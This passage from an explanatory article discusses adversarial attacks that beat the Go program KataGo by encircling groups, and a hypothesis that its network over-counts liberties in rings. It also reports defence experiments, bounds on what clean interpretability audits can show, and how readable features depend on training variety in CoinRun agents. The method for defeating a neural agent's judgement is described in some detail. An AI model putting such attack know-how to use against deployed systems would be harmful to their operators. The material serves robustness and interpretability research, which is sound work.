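KataGo misses many opportunities to save the ring. Its estimated chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the game can no longer be won. An alarm based on this estimate would go off too late to be useful.

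More search helped, but not enough:

| Visits per move | Games KataGo lost to the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Its search still fails to correct the mistake because it evaluates imagined positions with the same network. Those positions all contain the same ring, and averaging over them does not shrink an error they share. If the errors were independent, averaging over 4,096 positions would shrink a typical error by a factor of 64. The search can expose the shared error only if it is deep enough to reach the capture.

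A person can carry out the attack without a computer choosing the moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after letting the bot start with nine extra stones.

#### Wu's hypothesis about liberties

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts liberties in a way that fails when stones form a ring. A layer of 3 by 3 filters passes information only between neighbouring points, so the network may count liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. For example, if the total from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone has one liberty of its own, the total passed west is four.

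This works for a row of stones, or for any group that branches without closing on itself. Each stone adds its own liberties to the totals arriving from its neighbours, and nothing is counted twice. In a ring, the totals keep circulating, so the same liberties are added again on each lap. In a hypothetical ring of 20 stones with three liberties in all, a total travelling in one direction has gone round twice after 40 layers and reached six. With both directions added, the network counts about 12 liberties, so a group close to capture looks safe.

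If Wu is right, this comes very close to a hallucinated feature. A response that normally indicates liberties would indicate some that are not on the board, and the later layers would use it as they use a correct count. KataGo receives an exact list of stones rather than a picture, so the error would arise in its calculation, not its input.

Wu's main evidence is that the misjudgement goes away when he edits a position to break the ring but leave the inner group surrounded. He also found severe misjudgements of circular groups in three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo. This makes it hard to guard against the error by comparing several programs' estimates, since they may all be wrong.

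He was over 70% confident that this account is broadly right. He suggests that training did not fix the fault because large rings that are not already safe probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so a simple count that ignores them is nearly always right.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly in layer 26. Training KataGo on circular positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results suggest where the network mishandles rings, but they don't suggest that those channels store a count of liberties.

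No attribution study has confirmed the hypothesis. In the online discussion where Wu proposed it, another researcher mentioned a group that had studied a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. A good test would first find activations that encode the correct number of liberties in open groups. If Wu is right, the same activations should encode too high a number in rings, and the excess should grow from layer to layer. Setting them to the true count should lower the estimated chance of winning. Until someone runs this test, KataGo remains a clear case of a lasting misjudgement with an unknown internal cause.

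#### The defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its training games. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a 2023 network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

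Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, where any point on the board can exchange information with any other in a single layer. Each result below is against an adversary trained for that particular network:

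| Defence | Visits per move | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Training on circular positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. FAR.AI, the institute behind this research, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the December 2023 network lost only 27% of its games at 65,536 visits. The newly trained adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. ResTNet, a design that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks, also gave partial protection. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that the attack's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91% in a test on 24 games with circular patterns.

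The transformer result is evidence against a purely convolutional explanation. It is still consistent with Wu's point about rare training examples, because the transformer also learned from games against itself. The transformer may have learned a different faulty rule, or the same one by other means. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore such positions.

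They also found that training against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence. KataGo learned to handle each variant it encountered but did not generalise to the next one, although people find the variants about equally easy to defend against.

KataGo has changed since those tests. By August 2026, its developers had released their own transformer networks. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, these misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against newly trained circular attacks, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains.

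In July 2026, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) credits his win in the deciding game to calm play for territory. That is different from trapping a ring, so his victory does not settle the question either.

### What a clean audit can rule out

A clean search puts an upper bound on the rate of harmful false detections, just as it does for false detections in general. If an auditor checks 10,000 independent frames from an agent's ordinary play and finds no harmful case, the 95% bound is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

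(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives *p* ≈ 3/10,000, or 0.03% per frame, so a level of 300 frames could contain up to 0.09 harmful cases on average. Even with a perfect record, the chance of at least one harmful case per level could therefore be as high as about 9%, if the cases occur independently.

For CoinRun, counting failed levels gives a tighter limit on harmful hallucinations than auditing single frames. If a hallucination counts as harmful only when it makes the agent fail the level, harmful hallucinations can explain at most the 0.73% of levels that the agent lost. A frame audit would need about 123,000 clean frames to reach the same limit. Frame audits are mainly useful for finding false detections that have not yet caused a failure, so that researchers can test what would happen if they lasted longer.

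The bound on the per-frame error rate also doesn't determine how long each false detection lasts. At 0.03% per frame, one level in 11 might contain a one-frame false detection, or one level in 1,100 might contain a false detection that lasts 100 frames. The longer errors would be much rarer, but each would be far more likely to change an action that matters.

A bigger limitation is that the bound applies only to the kind of play the auditor sampled. If Wu's estimate for large rings is right, an audit of 1,000 ordinary games would have at least a 37% chance of containing no large ring, whereas the adversary aims for one in every game. No number of ordinary games would provide evidence about play against the adversary. An auditor who expects adversaries has to search for bad cases deliberately, and even then a clean result covers only the attacks the search could have found.

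Auditors can also overlook errors. If they recognise a share *s* of the harmful false detections they review, the bound becomes roughly 3/(10,000*s*). At *s* = 50% it doubles to 0.06%. When *s* is close to zero, a clean audit is almost no evidence that harmful false detections are rare, and *s* is nearly that low for some agents.

### Agents with few readable features

Hilton and colleagues trained further CoinRun agents on limited sets of levels, from 100 to 100,000. They trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then independently rated eight features from each network, judging whether a feature kept to the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense. The figures below are averages, with the lowest and highest of the four ratings in the last column:

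| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable | Range of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70–96% |

All of these agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. The ones trained on 100 levels seem to have memorized them. In the example Hilton and colleagues examined, the value rose smoothly throughout the level, as if the network had learned how many timesteps remained. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

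Hilton and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, that readable features tend to arise at a given level of detail if and only if training is varied enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features detect objects. The "only if" half is plausible because a network that can memorise its game levels has little need for a general coin detector. Hilton and colleagues expect the "if" half to hold often but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

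They call the hypothesis "highly unproven", and the evidence is thin. The two researchers who rated the features often disagreed. In one network, one of them rated 52.5% of the features readable and the other only 8.75%. They did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from the value graphs. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The overall rise is large enough that much of this noise would not erase it, but that does not show that variety caused the rise.

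A coin hallucination requires a feature that normally responds to coins, and the networks of agents trained on 100 levels may not have one. An auditor could therefore find no hallucinations in an agent that fails more than a third of new levels. Even if the auditor could read 20% of the features, and false detections were spread evenly over all of them, 10,000 frames without a detected hallucination would only put an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate, compared with 0.03% if every feature were readable. The even spread is a generous assumption, because features that nobody can name are probably not a random sample.

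KataGo, though strong, has a related problem. Its training games were varied in most respects but included hardly any large rings, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that such programs fail to represent circular shapes at all. Checking whether named features respond falsely would not reveal that a feature is missing.

An auditor can measure *s* instead of assuming it, for example by planting false detections in some of the frames and having someone else carry out the search. The auditor can plant one by adding a coin response beside a piece of scenery or by pasting in a curve already known to trigger one. If the searcher finds 40 of 50 planted cases, *s* is about 80% for errors of that kind. If the agent had no recognisable coin feature, the auditor would have nothing to plant and would learn this before reporting a clean result.
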